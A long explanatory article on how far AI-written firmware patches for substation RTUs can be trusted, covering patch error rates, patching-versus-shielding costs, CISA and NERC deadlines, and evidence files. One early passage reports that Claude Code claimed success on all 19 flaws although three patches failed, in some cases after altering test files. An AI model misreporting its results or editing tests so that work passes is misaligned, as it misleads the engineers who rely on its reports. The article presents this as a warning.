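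The team also had several tools write patches for the same flaw and asked another AI model to choose the best. The chosen patches were nearly always at least as good as those of the best single tool, and three candidates worked about as well as ten. But sometimes all the candidates are wrong, and then choosing among them doesn't help.

An AI system's own report of success is weak evidence. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, compared four ways of building a patching system on 19 Java flaws from the contest. Claude Code succeeded on 16, and the purpose-built systems on between 8 and 13. Claude Code had reported success on all 19, but in the other three cases the patched program failed its functional tests or Claude Code had altered the test files. Xu and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it blocked the triggering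 input and passed the tests, so the 16 are plausible patches. If a fifth of them were wrong, as with Team Atlanta's best combination, about 13 would be right.

Such scores depend heavily on how much the tests cover. PatchBench, a benchmark released in September 2026, compares a simple check, whether the triggering input still works, with fuller checks of security and behaviour. *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the simple check makes success rates look 1.83 times higher on average, so roughly 55 of every 100 patches that stop the known attack also pass the fuller checks. The agents had also memorised about one fix in four, reproducing the developers' published patch from their training data. A tool that does this on a public benchmark will do worse on an RTU whose firmware nobody outside the vendor has seen.

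The worst result comes from 1Password. Its researchers had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both newer than the models in Team Atlanta's test, write patches for six publicly known flaws. More than half of the 6,080 patches they analysed did not fully fix the flaw, according to EnGenious' *Your AI Agent Says the Vulnerability Is Fixed* (2026). The study was designed to measure how the quality of the information given to a model affects its patches, so some of the prompts contained errors, and results differed widely between the six flaws. The result therefore does not mean that newer models are worse. But real flaw reports also contain mistakes, so a vendor who passes one straight to an AI system should expect more wrong patches than the contest figures suggest.

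### How often people get it wrong

Human programmers also write wrong fixes. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes to released versions of Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 15% to 24% were incorrect, depending on the system. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, in which tasks running at the same time interfere with each other, 39% were incorrect. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 security fixes in 682 open-source projects. About 7% left the security hole at least partly open, and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way.

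The error rates for AI and human patches are not directly comparable, although they appear to put the best AI systems about level with operating-system programmers in 2011 and clearly behind people who write security patches. The human figures depend largely on mistakes that somebody later noticed, while the contest reviewers looked for errors in every patch, so the true human rates are probably higher. The human fixes had also been through whatever review their projects required, while the AI patches came straight from the tool. A fair comparison would use AI patches that a vendor's engineers had reviewed, but none of these studies measured that.

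Checking a patch by hand need not take long. Zhang and colleagues spent about one person-week per tool checking the contest patches. They had the organisers' data on the planted flaws, which made the work easier, but a vendor with only one patch to check can spend several days on it.

### From open-source programs to an RTU

These studies used open-source C and Java programs that already had tests. The results are relevant to RTU firmware because it is often written in C too and the flaws are of familiar types. But the firmware is closed-source, runs on special hardware and has to work within time limits. Five projects dropped out of the contest's scoring because they lacked the small test programs that feed inputs to the code. Two of them, the FreeRTOS kernel (an operating system for small devices) and lwIP (a compact network program for the same kind of hardware), were probably the closest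 in the contest to the software inside a controller.

Timing is the biggest gap. The automated checks set no time limits like a controller's, so a patch that made a program somewhat slower would have passed. The systems also did badly on flaws involving time. Seven of the Java flaws went unpatched by the finalists and the two simpler tools, and four of those were infinite loops. An infinite loop leaves no crash report to show where the fault is. A common wrong patch stopped the loop after a fixed number of passes. On an RTU, a high limit might still trip the watchdog, and a low one might cut off long but valid messages.

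The error rate may also be lower for vendor patches, because the vendor knows its own code, has test hardware, and has engineers who can reject a patch that looks odd. The models are also still improving. An approver who knows that the vendor tested the patch on that hardware and had its engineers review it could reasonably put the chance that it is wrong below one in five. An approver who knows only that the patch "passed all tests" should put the chance above one in five until they see records of what the tests covered.

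All 80 RTUs would receive the same patch, so one in five is the chance that every one of them has the same mistake, not a sign that about 16 of them will have trouble. In Team Atlanta's review, 55 of the 145 wrong patches changed or broke normal behaviour. At that proportion, the chance that the patch breaks something the utility needs is about 8%, or one in 13.

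## Whether to patch now, shield the device or wait

An 8% chance that the patch breaks something useful is worth taking if an attacker is likely to get into the RTU this week, but not if nobody can reach the device. The utility can install the patch now, wait for tests and a maintenance window, or shield the RTU in the meantime. Shielding leaves the flawed code unchanged but reduces the chance that somebody exploits the flaw, for example by disconnecting the device from the internet or filtering its traffic.

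### Comparing the two risks

A simple formula puts both dangers on one scale:

expected cost = P(exploited while waiting) × loss from exploitation + P(patch fails) × loss from failure

Waiting to patch raises the chance of an attack, because every extra day gives attackers another try. It also lowers the chance that the patch fails, because the owner has time to test it and other customers may run into its faults first.

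*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) models this trade-off for ordinary computer systems. The researchers looked for the point where two curves cross, one of which is the cost of recovering from a failed update multiplied by the probability of failure, according to *When should one apply security patches?*, a summary on the news site LWN. They also collected data on real patches. Shostack, a co-author, reports in a mailing-list post, *Microsoft and Security*, that vendors eventually replaced about one patch in six, mostly within about 30 days, so waiting a month would have avoided most of the replaced patches.

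That finding applies only partly to controllers. Popular software has enough users to expose a bad patch within weeks, but an RTU model may have a few dozen owners. If they all wait for someone else to install the patch first, they learn nothing from the month's delay. Controller owners therefore benefit from waiting mainly if they use the time to test the patch.

### An exposed RTU and an isolated one

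All the numbers in this example are invented. The loss from exploitation is 100 units and the loss from a failed patch is 40, since an attacker might open breakers while a failed patch probably only cuts off remote control. A patch that the utility has not tested itself fails 5% of the time, and a tested one 0.5%. The expected loss from patching today is 0.05 × 40 = 2.0 units. For a tested patch, it is 0.2 units plus whatever risk builds up during the wait.

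Suppose the RTU is reachable from the internet and attackers have a 1% chance of exploiting it each day. Waiting 60 days carries a 45.3% chance of exploitation (1 − 0.99^60), an expected loss of 45.3 units, and the tested patch brings the total to 45.5. A shield that stops 80% of attempts cuts the daily risk to 0.2%. For an isolated RTU, the assumed daily risk is 0.02%, or about 7% a year.

| Plan | Exposed RTU, 1% a day | Isolated RTU, 0.02% a day |
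|---|---|---|
| Patch today without testing | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| Test for three days without a shield, then patch | 3.2 | 0.26 |
| Wait 60 days, then install the tested patch | 45.5 | 1.39 |
| Shield, wait 60 days, then install the tested patch | 11.5 | 0.44 |
| Shield, test for three days, then patch | 0.8 | 0.21 |

Shielding the RTU and testing for three days is the best choice in both columns, but the ranking of the other plans depends on whether the RTU is exposed or isolated. Patching today without testing is the second-best choice for the exposed RTU and the worst for the isolated one. Even three days of testing is too long for the exposed RTU if nothing shields it.

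The table leaves out the cost of sending a crew outside the normal schedule. For the isolated RTU, patching after three days saves only 0.23 units compared with waiting behind a shield for 60 days. That is about 0.6% of the loss from a failed patch, and a special trip to the substation almost certainly costs more. The isolated RTU should therefore wait for its maintenance window. For the exposed RTU, patching after three days instead of waiting saves 10.7 units, which would pay for substantial overtime.

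### Which assumptions change the ranking

The daily risk matters most, and it is the number the utility knows least about. For an isolated RTU, waiting 60 days without a shield is better than patching untested as long as the daily risk stays below 0.03%. That is about 10% a year, which no engineer can reliably distinguish from the 7% in the example. With the 80% shield, waiting is better until the daily risk reaches 0.15%, so besides protecting against attackers, the shield leaves the utility more room for error in its risk estimate.

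By the same numbers, testing saves 1.8 units, so it is worth doing until the extra risk of attack cancels out that saving. On the exposed RTU, that happens in less than two days without a shield and in about nine days with one. On the isolated RTU, it takes about 90 days.

Other assumptions can also reverse a choice:

- **How good the tests are.** Three days behind the shield cost 0.6 units on the exposed RTU, so testing has to lower the chance of failure by at least 1.5 percentage points, say from 5% to 3.5%. A bench test that never simulates a storm may not manage that.
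- **How good the shield is.** It has to stop about 40% of attempts for three days of testing to beat patching the exposed RTU today.
- **What a failed patch costs.** Once it costs more than about two-thirds as much as an attack, three days of testing beats patching today even without a shield. A protection relay could easily be in that position, since a failed relay patch may leave a line unprotected.

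The formula also assumes that installing the patch removes the flaw. If one AI-written patch in five is wrong and 8% break something, roughly 12% may leave the flaw reachable or add a new one. If all of those leave it reachable, a utility that took down the shield on the day it patched an exposed RTU would run an average risk of 5.4 units over the next 60 days, more than twice the figure for patching without tests. Leaving the shield up reduces that to about 1.4. Good tests would lower both risks, but the shield should stay up after the patch is installed.

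### Shielding and its limits

The simplest way to shield a device is to take it off the public internet. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, issued with the FBI and other departments, recommends this first. An RTU can end up on the internet because a contractor once fitted a cellular modem for remote maintenance and nobody removed it. Removing the modem needs no restart and blocks attacks on every flaw an outsider could have reached through it, including undiscovered ones.

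If an RTU must stay connected, a firewall at the substation can block all messages except those from the control server and its standby. This stops an attacker elsewhere on the network, but not one who has taken over the control server, because those messages come from an approved address.

A filter that decodes the control protocol can go further. For the invented parser flaw, it would check each message's declared length and drop any message over 256 bytes. Engineers sometimes call this a virtual patch, and it can fail much as the real patch can. If somebody writes "256 or more" instead of "more than 256", the filter drops the same legitimate commands as the faulty patch described earlier. Because it decodes messages, the filter may also have parser flaws of its own, and it cannot read encrypted traffic without the keys. But engineers can remove a bad rule in seconds, without restarting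 the RTU or driving to the substation, provided they can still reach the firewall.

The utility can also switch off functions it does not use. If the flaw were in a web page for configuring the RTU, turning off the page might be enough, but the RTU cannot work without its message parser.

Complete isolation is the most drastic way to shield a device. CISA and international partners published *CI Fortify – Advice for isolating vital systems* for owners who may have to cut off vital OT during a serious incident. *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, a summary from the water industry's security-sharing body, WaterISAC, advises owners to map every connection, including vendor access, and to test the isolation plan periodically. It also warns that isolated equipment could stop working if it depends on office systems such as login directories and time signals. A more basic problem is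 that disconnecting a substation RTU from the control centre takes away the operator's remote view and control, just as a failed patch would. Losing them may be worth it for a few hours during an attack, but hardly for 60 days of waiting.

A shield can also become less effective over time, for example when a technician opens a firewall rule for one job and forgets to close it, or a vendor installs a new remote connection. If an 80% shield is really 50% effective, the expected loss from waiting 60 days with the exposed RTU is about 26 units instead of 11.5. The shield may need patches too, as an American utility learned in 2019 when an attacker kept rebooting its firewalls. An owner who relies on a shield should at least test it by trying to send the hostile message from every connected network to a spare RTU behind it, and repeat the test after each network change.

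### CISA's three-day deadline

US federal agencies will soon have fixed deadlines based on a similar comparison. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, a compulsory order to civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives the growing use of AI by attackers as one reason for haste, since it may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Agencies set their deadlines by answering four questions:

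- Is the device publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the device, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for each catalogued flaw and leaves the agency to work out exposure itself. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, lists the 16 possible combinations. They are rearranged here to show what difference exposure makes.

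| Known exploited? | Automatable? | Control gained | Deadline if exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, with forensic check | 14 days |
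| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, with forensic check | 3 days, with forensic check |

A forensic check looks for signs that an attacker has already broken in. Press and vendor accounts differ on when the three-day deadline applies. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* correctly gives the example of a flaw that meets all four criteria, but any three are enough. Nozomi Networks' *How to Meet the OMB M-26-14 and CISA BOD 26-04 Cybersecurity Requirements* describes the top tier as known exploited flaws that could give an attacker total control, but the deadline for such a flaw is 14 days if the device is not exposed and the attack cannot be automated.

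Taking a device off the internet can extend the deadline for fixing it, but does not count as a fix. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, by lawyers at Covington, reports that the deadlines change with the circumstances and gives disconnection as an example. If a flaw has no known attacks but an attacker could automate its exploitation to gain total control, disconnecting the device extends the deadline from 3 days to 60. If attackers are already exploiting that flaw, disconnection does not extend the deadline.

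The directive covers civilian federal agencies, and contractors only where their contracts require it. A federal body that runs transmission lines, such as the Bonneville Power Administration, presumably has to comply. The directive does not bind private utilities, though CISA (2026) recommends its approach to any organisation. Its introduction refers to protecting information technology and does not mention OT, but Nozomi Networks, which sells OT monitoring to agencies, says OT is in scope wherever it is part of an agency's information system. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines.

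All four questions are about the flaw and the device's exposure to attack, not what happens if the patch fails, so the directive covers only the first half of the expected-cost formula. That omission hardly matters for an office laptop, but three days may be too short to test a controller's patch on a bench, let alone to arrange an outage. The deadline may be hard to meet even for ordinary computers. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, said on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could do it, according to CyberScoop. Few flaws should fall under the three-day deadline, however. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% did, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

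If, in the invented case, nobody has exploited the parser flaw yet but an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control, the directive would allow 60 days for an RTU on a private network and three days for one on the internet. The expected-cost table also favours acting sooner on the internet-connected RTU, provided the utility uses the three days to test the patch while the device is shielded.

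### The 35-day rule for the grid

NERC's patching standard, CIP-007-6, is mandatory for most large North American utilities. Rosemond's *Security Patch Management*, written for utilities in Texas, explains that the owner must check for new security patches at least every 35 days and decide which ones apply to its equipment. Within 35 days of that evaluation, the owner must install the patch, write a mitigation plan or revise an existing one, according to *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards. A patch released the day after one check can therefore wait about 70 days before the owner must install it or include it in a mitigation plan.

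A mitigation plan sets out how the owner will reduce the danger and by when. A typical plan would be to shield the RTU until the next maintenance window. The owner chooses the end date, and a senior manager or delegate can approve an extension. CIP-007 thus requires utilities to make a dated decision about each patch, but they do not have to install it.

FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), an order of 19 March from the US energy regulator, approved a new version of the standard, CIP-007-7.1, along with ten other revised standards. They take effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), though utilities may adopt them early. NERC's *CIP-007-7*, the text before minor corrections, keeps both 35-day periods and the option of a mitigation plan. The standard applies to systems that NERC classes as having a high or medium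 impact on the grid, so whether it covers the 80 RTUs in the invented example depends on how the utility has classified its substations.

The main criticism of the rule is that it treats all patches alike. An article on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, points out that a patch for a harmless flaw sets the same deadline as one for a dangerous flaw. The burden will grow if AI tools lead vendors to issue many more patches, because staff will have to evaluate each one. The standard also doesn't cover a flaw until a patch exists, as ReliabilityFirst notes. An owner who learns of a flaw in a controller that the vendor no longer supports has no CIP-007 deadline for dealing with it, and probably needs a shield most.

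### The argument over speed

People who want faster patching argue that AI has made waiting riskier. When a vendor publishes new firmware, an attacker can compare it with the old version, see which code changed and work out the flaw. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks, but AI tools can now do much of the work. Releasing a patch may therefore raise the daily risk for every device that does not yet have it. If the daily risk for the isolated RTU rose tenfold to 0.2%, the expected loss from waiting 60 days without a shield would be 11.5 units instead of 1.39, and patching today without tests would be much better.

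Most organisations patch far more slowly than that. According to CISA officials quoted by CyberScoop, who cite Verizon's figures, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the known-exploited catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. At a daily risk of 1%, an exposed device would have a 35% chance of being attacked successfully in that time.

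The opposing camp, including Langner and Solsona Zea et al., wants owners to reduce exposure first and patch controllers selectively. Their technical argument, which doesn't depend on anything these firms sell, is that many controllers obey any correctly formed command without checking who sent it. An attacker who can get a message to such a controller can order a breaker to open without exploiting a parser flaw. In Poland, the attackers got into the RTUs through a default account, so a perfect parser would not have kept them out.

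If an exposed RTU has a further 0.5% daily risk from open commands and weak passwords, that adds about 26 units of expected cost over 60 days. Patching the parser would not reduce this added cost, but disconnecting the RTU from the internet would remove most of it, along with most of the risk from the parser flaw.

The risk also grows with the number of patches. If AI tools led the vendor to issue twelve firmware patches a year and the utility installed them all untested, each with a 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 46%. With tested patches it would be about 6%. Combining several fixes in one release would lower it further and require fewer restarts. Faster discovery of flaws is therefore also a reason to test properly and to patch in batches.

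The exposure-first camp has the better argument for most controllers, because shielding works against flaws that nobody has found and mistakes that no patch will fix. The argument is weakest when it assumes that a device is isolated, because owners often believe a network is closed when a vendor's remote connection or an office computer leads into it. An attacker who finds that route could use a flaw that has been left in place for years. Shielding can therefore justify delaying a patch, but it only rarely justifies not patching at all.

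For the invented utility, this means checking all 80 substations for forgotten modems this week and putting a length filter in front of the RTUs once it has worked on a spare unit. The utility can then test the patch for several weeks and have crews install it in the normal maintenance windows. It should also decide now which events would make it patch sooner, such as CISA adding the flaw to its catalogue, someone publishing attack code, or staff discovering that one of the RTUs is on the internet.

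## The evidence a patch should carry

Several weeks of testing will help the hypothetical utility only if someone can check the results. An evidence file is the set of records that accompanies a patch so that others can judge it. The vendor supplies most of them, and the utility adds results from its own test bench. The earlier cost comparison assumed that testing cuts the chance of a failed patch from 5% to 0.5%, which requires the tests to catch about nine in ten bad patches.

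### The right file for the right device

The file begins with the device model, its hardware revision, the old and new firmware versions, and a hash of the new firmware. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. If the hash of the crew's copy matches the recorded one, the crew is carrying the same firmware that the engineers tested. The hash doesn't show who made the firmware or whether it works. Staff should read the hardware revision from the RTUs themselves, because purchase records may miss a unit replaced years ago. An entry such as "RTU firmware, latest version" is inadequate because it may mean different code next month.

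The vendor's digital signature proves that the file came from someone holding the vendor's secret key and that nobody has altered it since. A hash on the same web page as the download is much weaker evidence, because an intruder who replaced the file could replace the hash too. A build record lists the source code version, the compiler and its settings. The best evidence that the file matches this record is a second build on a separate machine that produces an identical file. For an AI-written patch, the record should also name the model and give the number of candidate patches it tried. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that sampling more candidates also increases the chance that a bad one will pass incomplete tests. None of this evidence shows that the code is right, because a vendor can sign a faulty patch.

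### The flaw and the attack

An account of the cause should trace the crash back to the mistaken line of code and list every other place the mistake occurs. One of the vendor's engineers should write the account, or at least be able to defend it without the AI system's help. This shows that somebody understands the flaw, though the patch may still not do what the account describes. "Improved input handling in the communications module" is too vague to help anyone find other copies of the mistake. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists several real fixes that proved incomplete. One was for PyYAML, a library that reads configuration files, and attackers could still run their own code after it was applied.

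A patch should also come with a demonstration that the hostile message works before the patch is applied and fails afterwards. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a useful third step, removing the patch to check that the attack works again. Without this step, a loose cable or a changed bench setting could explain why the attack stopped. All 23 AI-written patches in that work passed the three-step check, but the paper presents them only as candidate fixes because the check covers a single attack.

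Testing a patch against variants of the original attack matters more than repeating that attack. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent patch known flaws in 101 C, C++ and Java cases while another attacked each patched program. In 41% of runs, the attacker found a different working exploit for the same flaw after the patch had blocked the original one. Patches written by people can also miss variants. In 2016 the maintainers of plexus-utils, a Java library, tried to stop archives from writing files outside a chosen folder by checking how each path began. If the chosen folder was called "target", a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" also passed the check, and the gap stayed open for more than nine years.

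For the invented RTU, the variants should include messages of 257 bytes, 4,000 bytes and the largest length the protocol can express. Others should state a length that differs from their actual length, arrive in two pieces, or carry a command instead of a poll. Iranmanesh and colleagues record each attempt as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, and an evidence file should do the same. If the bench's network switch dropped the hostile message, the RTU was not tested, because the message never reached it. One message sent once is too little evidence for an entry that reads "exploit no longer works", and even a long list of blocked variants shows only that this search found no way in.

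### What has to keep working

Regression tests check whether a patch has broken anything that worked before. For an RTU, they should cover polls, breaker commands, alarms, time signals and every protocol option the utility uses, including valid messages at the limits of each allowed range. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) describes an AI-written patch for a flaw that let attackers bypass a login. The patch stopped the known attack by leaving the password out of a stored record, but this disrupted normal logins, so the patch passed the attack test and failed the functional tests.

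A record that says "all tests passed" should also list the functions tested and give the number of skipped tests and time-outs, because regression tests prove nothing about functions they don't cover. The software that reads the results can also misread them. In one audit that Wu and colleagues review, correcting errors in how a program read test logs changed the verdicts on 64 patches in one benchmark and 79 in another that overlapped with it.

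The worst-case cycle time is the longest pass through the controller's program under the heaviest realistic load. Engineers measure it on the real hardware with the old and the new firmware, and compare both results with the watchdog's limit. At 20 milliseconds a pass, a controller completes 180,000 passes an hour. If one of them takes 60 milliseconds, the average is still 20.0, but a watchdog set at 50 will stop the controller. A record that gives only averages would not show the slow pass. Even the longest pass measured in a test may not be the longest possible. Some vendors can also calculate an upper limit from the code and the processor's timing, which is stronger evidence if the calculation matches the hardware.

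To show that settings and stored data survive a restart, engineers give every setting a distinctive value, install the patch, restart the RTU and read everything back. They should also check stored event records, counters and the state of the outputs. Testing with factory defaults is a common mistake, because an RTU that lost all its settings and reverted to the defaults would pass. The test shows what happens when power fails during the restart only if someone deliberately cuts the power partway through.

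A hardware-in-the-loop test connects a real RTU to a simulated substation. Engineers simulate a short circuit, open several breakers at once, flood the RTU with alarms and interrupt its communications. The record should show whether each event reached the control server in the right order and with the correct timestamp. This test gives the best evidence of how the patch behaves during a fault. The evidence is weaker if the simulation leaves out equipment found in the real substation, such as an old relay that responds slowly, or if engineers simulate only normal operation.

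The vendor's compatibility statement lists the hardware revisions, SCADA software versions and protocol options the vendor tested the patch with. It cannot cover control logic the vendor has never seen. "Compatible with all version 4 products" is a bad statement unless the vendor tested them all.

The last item is proof that the utility can roll an RTU back to its old firmware. Engineers do this on the bench, then repeat the settings and command tests. A successful bench test doesn't show whether a crew could do the same at a substation that has lost communications. The weakest evidence is a statement in the manual that the device supports downgrades.

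### Comparing the old and new firmware

Comparing the two binaries, the files of machine instructions that the RTU runs, can show that the vendor changed only the parser. Source code is not enough to show this. In 2024 developers discovered a backdoor hidden in released versions of XZ Utils, a compression tool on many Linux machines. *VeriBin* cites that case as a reason to check binaries even when the source is available.

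Engineers compare the original and patched files by matching their functions and explaining each difference. Counting changed bytes doesn't work well, because a one-line change in the source can shift code and addresses throughout the file, as *Minimal Binary Patching for Safety-Critical Systems* explains. Reporting only that the files are "99.8% identical" is inadequate, because the other 0.2% could contain a backdoor. *Locate, Then Reason* (2026) also warns that high similarity does not establish that the fix is present.

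Formal equivalence checking goes further than running the code on chosen inputs. A checker treats the input as an unknown and works out what each version does for every value it could take. In the invented parser, suppose the message's stated length is n. When n is 256 or less, both versions copy the message and continue. When n is greater than 256, the old version overruns its memory and the new one rejects the message. The checker reports that the versions differ when n > 256, which is the change the engineer intended. For the faulty version that also rejects 256-byte messages, it would report n ≥ 256, exposing the error even if nobody had thought to test that length.

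According to *Macaw* (2024), PATE, a tool from the research company Galois, takes the original binary as the specification and summarises the conditions under which the patched binary behaves differently. VeriBin checks whether a patch is "safe to apply", meaning that the patch changes nothing that could break the original program's functions. In a simpler example, *JBMC* (2023) proves that functions from two releases of a medical device compute the same absolute value for a signal.

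These proofs have limits that matter on a controller. A proof that everything else behaves as before does not show that the flaw is gone, and any flaw in the unchanged code remains. A proof about results normally does not cover timing either, so a patch that slows the parser can still pass. The proof also relies on a model of the processor and its memory. Ecosyste.ms' *Patches Assured up to Trace Equivalence* lists ARM and PowerPC among PATE's subjects. Both are common in embedded equipment, but an RTU with another processor might need a different tool.

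PATE came out of Assured Micropatching, a programme that DARPA (2019) launched to speed up the repair of old software in critical systems, sometimes without the source code. A micropatch changes as few bytes as possible, which limits side effects and makes a proof more practical. VIBES, another tool from the programme, inserts a small source-level patch into an existing binary. Draper's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities* describes a formal proof that VIBES makes only the intended change, and the tool's developers want that proof to support recertification.

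DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025) reports that the programme produced micropatches for embedded systems with proofs that they preserve the original functions, and that this cut testing and deployment from months to days. Assured Information Security's *DARPA Researchers, Students and Industry Partners Demonstrate Micropatching to Secure Legacy Software* lists NASA, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory and the engine maker Cummins among the partners, and describes a November 2023 hackathon at Cummins where students and engineers tried the tools. Both accounts come from the sponsor or participants, and DARPA's overview gives no count of patches or failures. Such proofs look feasible for small changes, but a utility should not yet expect one from every RTU vendor. A function-by-function comparison is a reasonable minimum.

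### Who writes the tests

An AI system that misunderstands the message protocol will probably make the same mistake in the patch and in its tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this with five language models in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs the models had written for short Python exercises, then had the models write tests. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

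If a patch has a 5% chance of failure, a test set that catches 14% of faults lowers that chance to 4.3%, and one that catches 25% lowers it to 3.8%. Both are far above 0.5%. The researchers had removed the faults that were easiest to find, so tests of real firmware may do better, but independence alone won't bring the chance down to 0.5%. The testers also need a good specification and knowledge of the equipment.

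A test also stops being independent evidence once its results go back to the system that writes the patch. Wu and colleagues review an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 229 patches that passed AI-generated tests. Fifty of them, or 22%, failed other tests that the system had not seen. After the system revised its patches using the results of the generated tests, 251 passed those tests, but 64 of the 251, or 25%, failed the unseen ones.

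For the invented RTU, independent checking requires at least the following:

- Somebody outside the patching team writes tests from the protocol specification and the utility's operating requirements, without reading the patch. They may use an AI system, preferably a different model with none of the first one's notes.
- The patching system sees neither these tests nor their results until the vendor has fixed the final version. If a failure leads to a new version, the testers write some fresh tests for it.
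- Equipment outside the RTU judges the result. Wu and colleagues describe an early experiment on the programming language PHP in which the patched interpreter helped judge its own tests. An RTU's report that it opened a breaker has the same weakness, so a separate instrument should measure the output contact.
- An engineer who knows the process decides what an unexpected difference means.

Independent tests can also be wrong. In one project that Wu and colleagues cite, researchers strengthened the tests for 500 programming tasks, then found that for 53 of them a patch could pass the new tests only by reproducing some quirk of the official fix. In another, reviewers examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the official fixes. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about 51. A utility should expect some disputes with its vendor over failed tests, and the file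 should record how they ended.

### What 300 clean runs show

Some faults are intermittent. An RTU might start correctly 99 times and hang the next time, so one successful restart proves little. If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For 300 runs:

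(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is roughly 3/n, here 3/300 or 1%. One failure in the 300 runs would raise it to about 1.6%.

If each restart had a 1% chance of failing, a utility restarting 80 RTUs would have a 55% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99^80). To be confident that this chance is below 5%, the utility would need about 4,700 test restarts without a failure. At five minutes each, these would take 16 days of continuous testing, which is practical on an automated bench but tedious by hand.

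The bigger problem is that 300 runs on one bench may not be independent. Firmware given the same message, settings and starting state usually does the same thing, so 300 repeats can amount to a single test. The runs may also cover only one hardware revision, one power supply and one steady temperature.

Suppose a utility has 80 substations and a patch's test result depends entirely on a substation's settings. If the utility runs 30 tests with the settings from each of ten substations and all 300 pass, it has only ten independent trials. At 95% confidence, those trials cannot rule out failures at as many as 19 of the 80 substations. Testing each of the 80 settings files once would show whether any of them causes a failure, and would take only 80 runs. The utility could then use the other 220 runs to vary message timing, supply voltage, temperature and the moment of restart. The patch's evidence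 file should therefore record the number of runs and what changed between them.

### What existing rules ask for

IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2015), usually called 62443-2-3, is international guidance on patching control systems. Its patch statuses separate the vendor's judgement from the owner's. "Approved" means that the patch has passed the vendor's tests. "Authorised" means that the owner has released it under company standards, normally after testing it under conditions that accurately reflect the production environment. The definition also allows an owner to authorise a patch that "by inspection did not need testing", but owners should not use this exception for AI-written firmware.

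The guidance also defines a standard file format for exchanging information about patches and their compatibility. Peterson (2023), who writes about control-system security, quotes its advice that vendors analyse and verify all patches for their products, including those for third-party software. He says that vendors test compatibility and tell their customers the results, but that this exchange is not automated. *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems*, by Parsons, cites a survey in which 34% of teams applied vendor-validated patches on a schedule set by engineers after testing.

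Under NERC's mandatory CIP-010 standard, a North American utility must keep a baseline for each system the standard covers, including its firmware version, software, open network ports and security patches. The utility must authorise every change to that baseline and update the record within 30 days. It must also verify who supplied the software and that nobody has altered it (Ferris, 2025, *CIP-010-4 R1*). This last duty applies only where a method of checking exists, so a utility can comply without checking anything if the vendor publishes no hash or signature.

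CIP-010's testing rules cover only security controls, such as passwords, open ports and logging, so a utility could comply fully without ever checking that a patched RTU can open a breaker. Before a change, the utility must identify which of its required security controls the change could affect, and afterwards it must verify that they still work. A separate duty to test before installation covers only high-impact systems, which are in major control centres, so it doesn't apply to substation RTUs. NERC has drafted a successor, *CIP-010-5* (2024), and utilities should check its wording before they design their forms around the existing version.

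NIST's OT guide, SP 800-82, calls for testing under field conditions. It builds on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which adds a separate test environment for high-impact systems. According to the explanation reproduced in Tenable's *CM 4(1)*, the separation may be physical or logical but must keep tests from affecting operations. These three documents give an owner a good framework for keeping records and testing, but the owner still has to specify the attack variants, the worst-case load and the binary comparison in the vendor contract.

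### The completed file for the invented case

Everything in this file is invented. The vendor supplied the first four items, as well as the binary comparison and the compatibility statement, except for the attack variants, which an outside laboratory wrote. The utility and the laboratory produced the rest. The utility set the RTU's watchdog limit at 50 milliseconds.

| Item | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
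| Device and file | Firmware 4.2.0 to 4.2.1; 71 RTUs of hardware revision B and 9 of revision C; hash matches the tested file | Pass |
| Signature and build | Valid signature; second build identical; AI system tried 14 candidate patches | Pass |
| Cause | Parser trusts the stated message length; same mistake found and corrected in the command function | Pass |
| Attack and variants | Original message crashes 4.2.0, fails on 4.2.1 and works again after reversal; 46 variants blocked, one of them after an inconclusive first run | Pass |
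| Regression tests | 412 tests written from the protocol specification, none skipped; valid 256-byte messages accepted | Pass |
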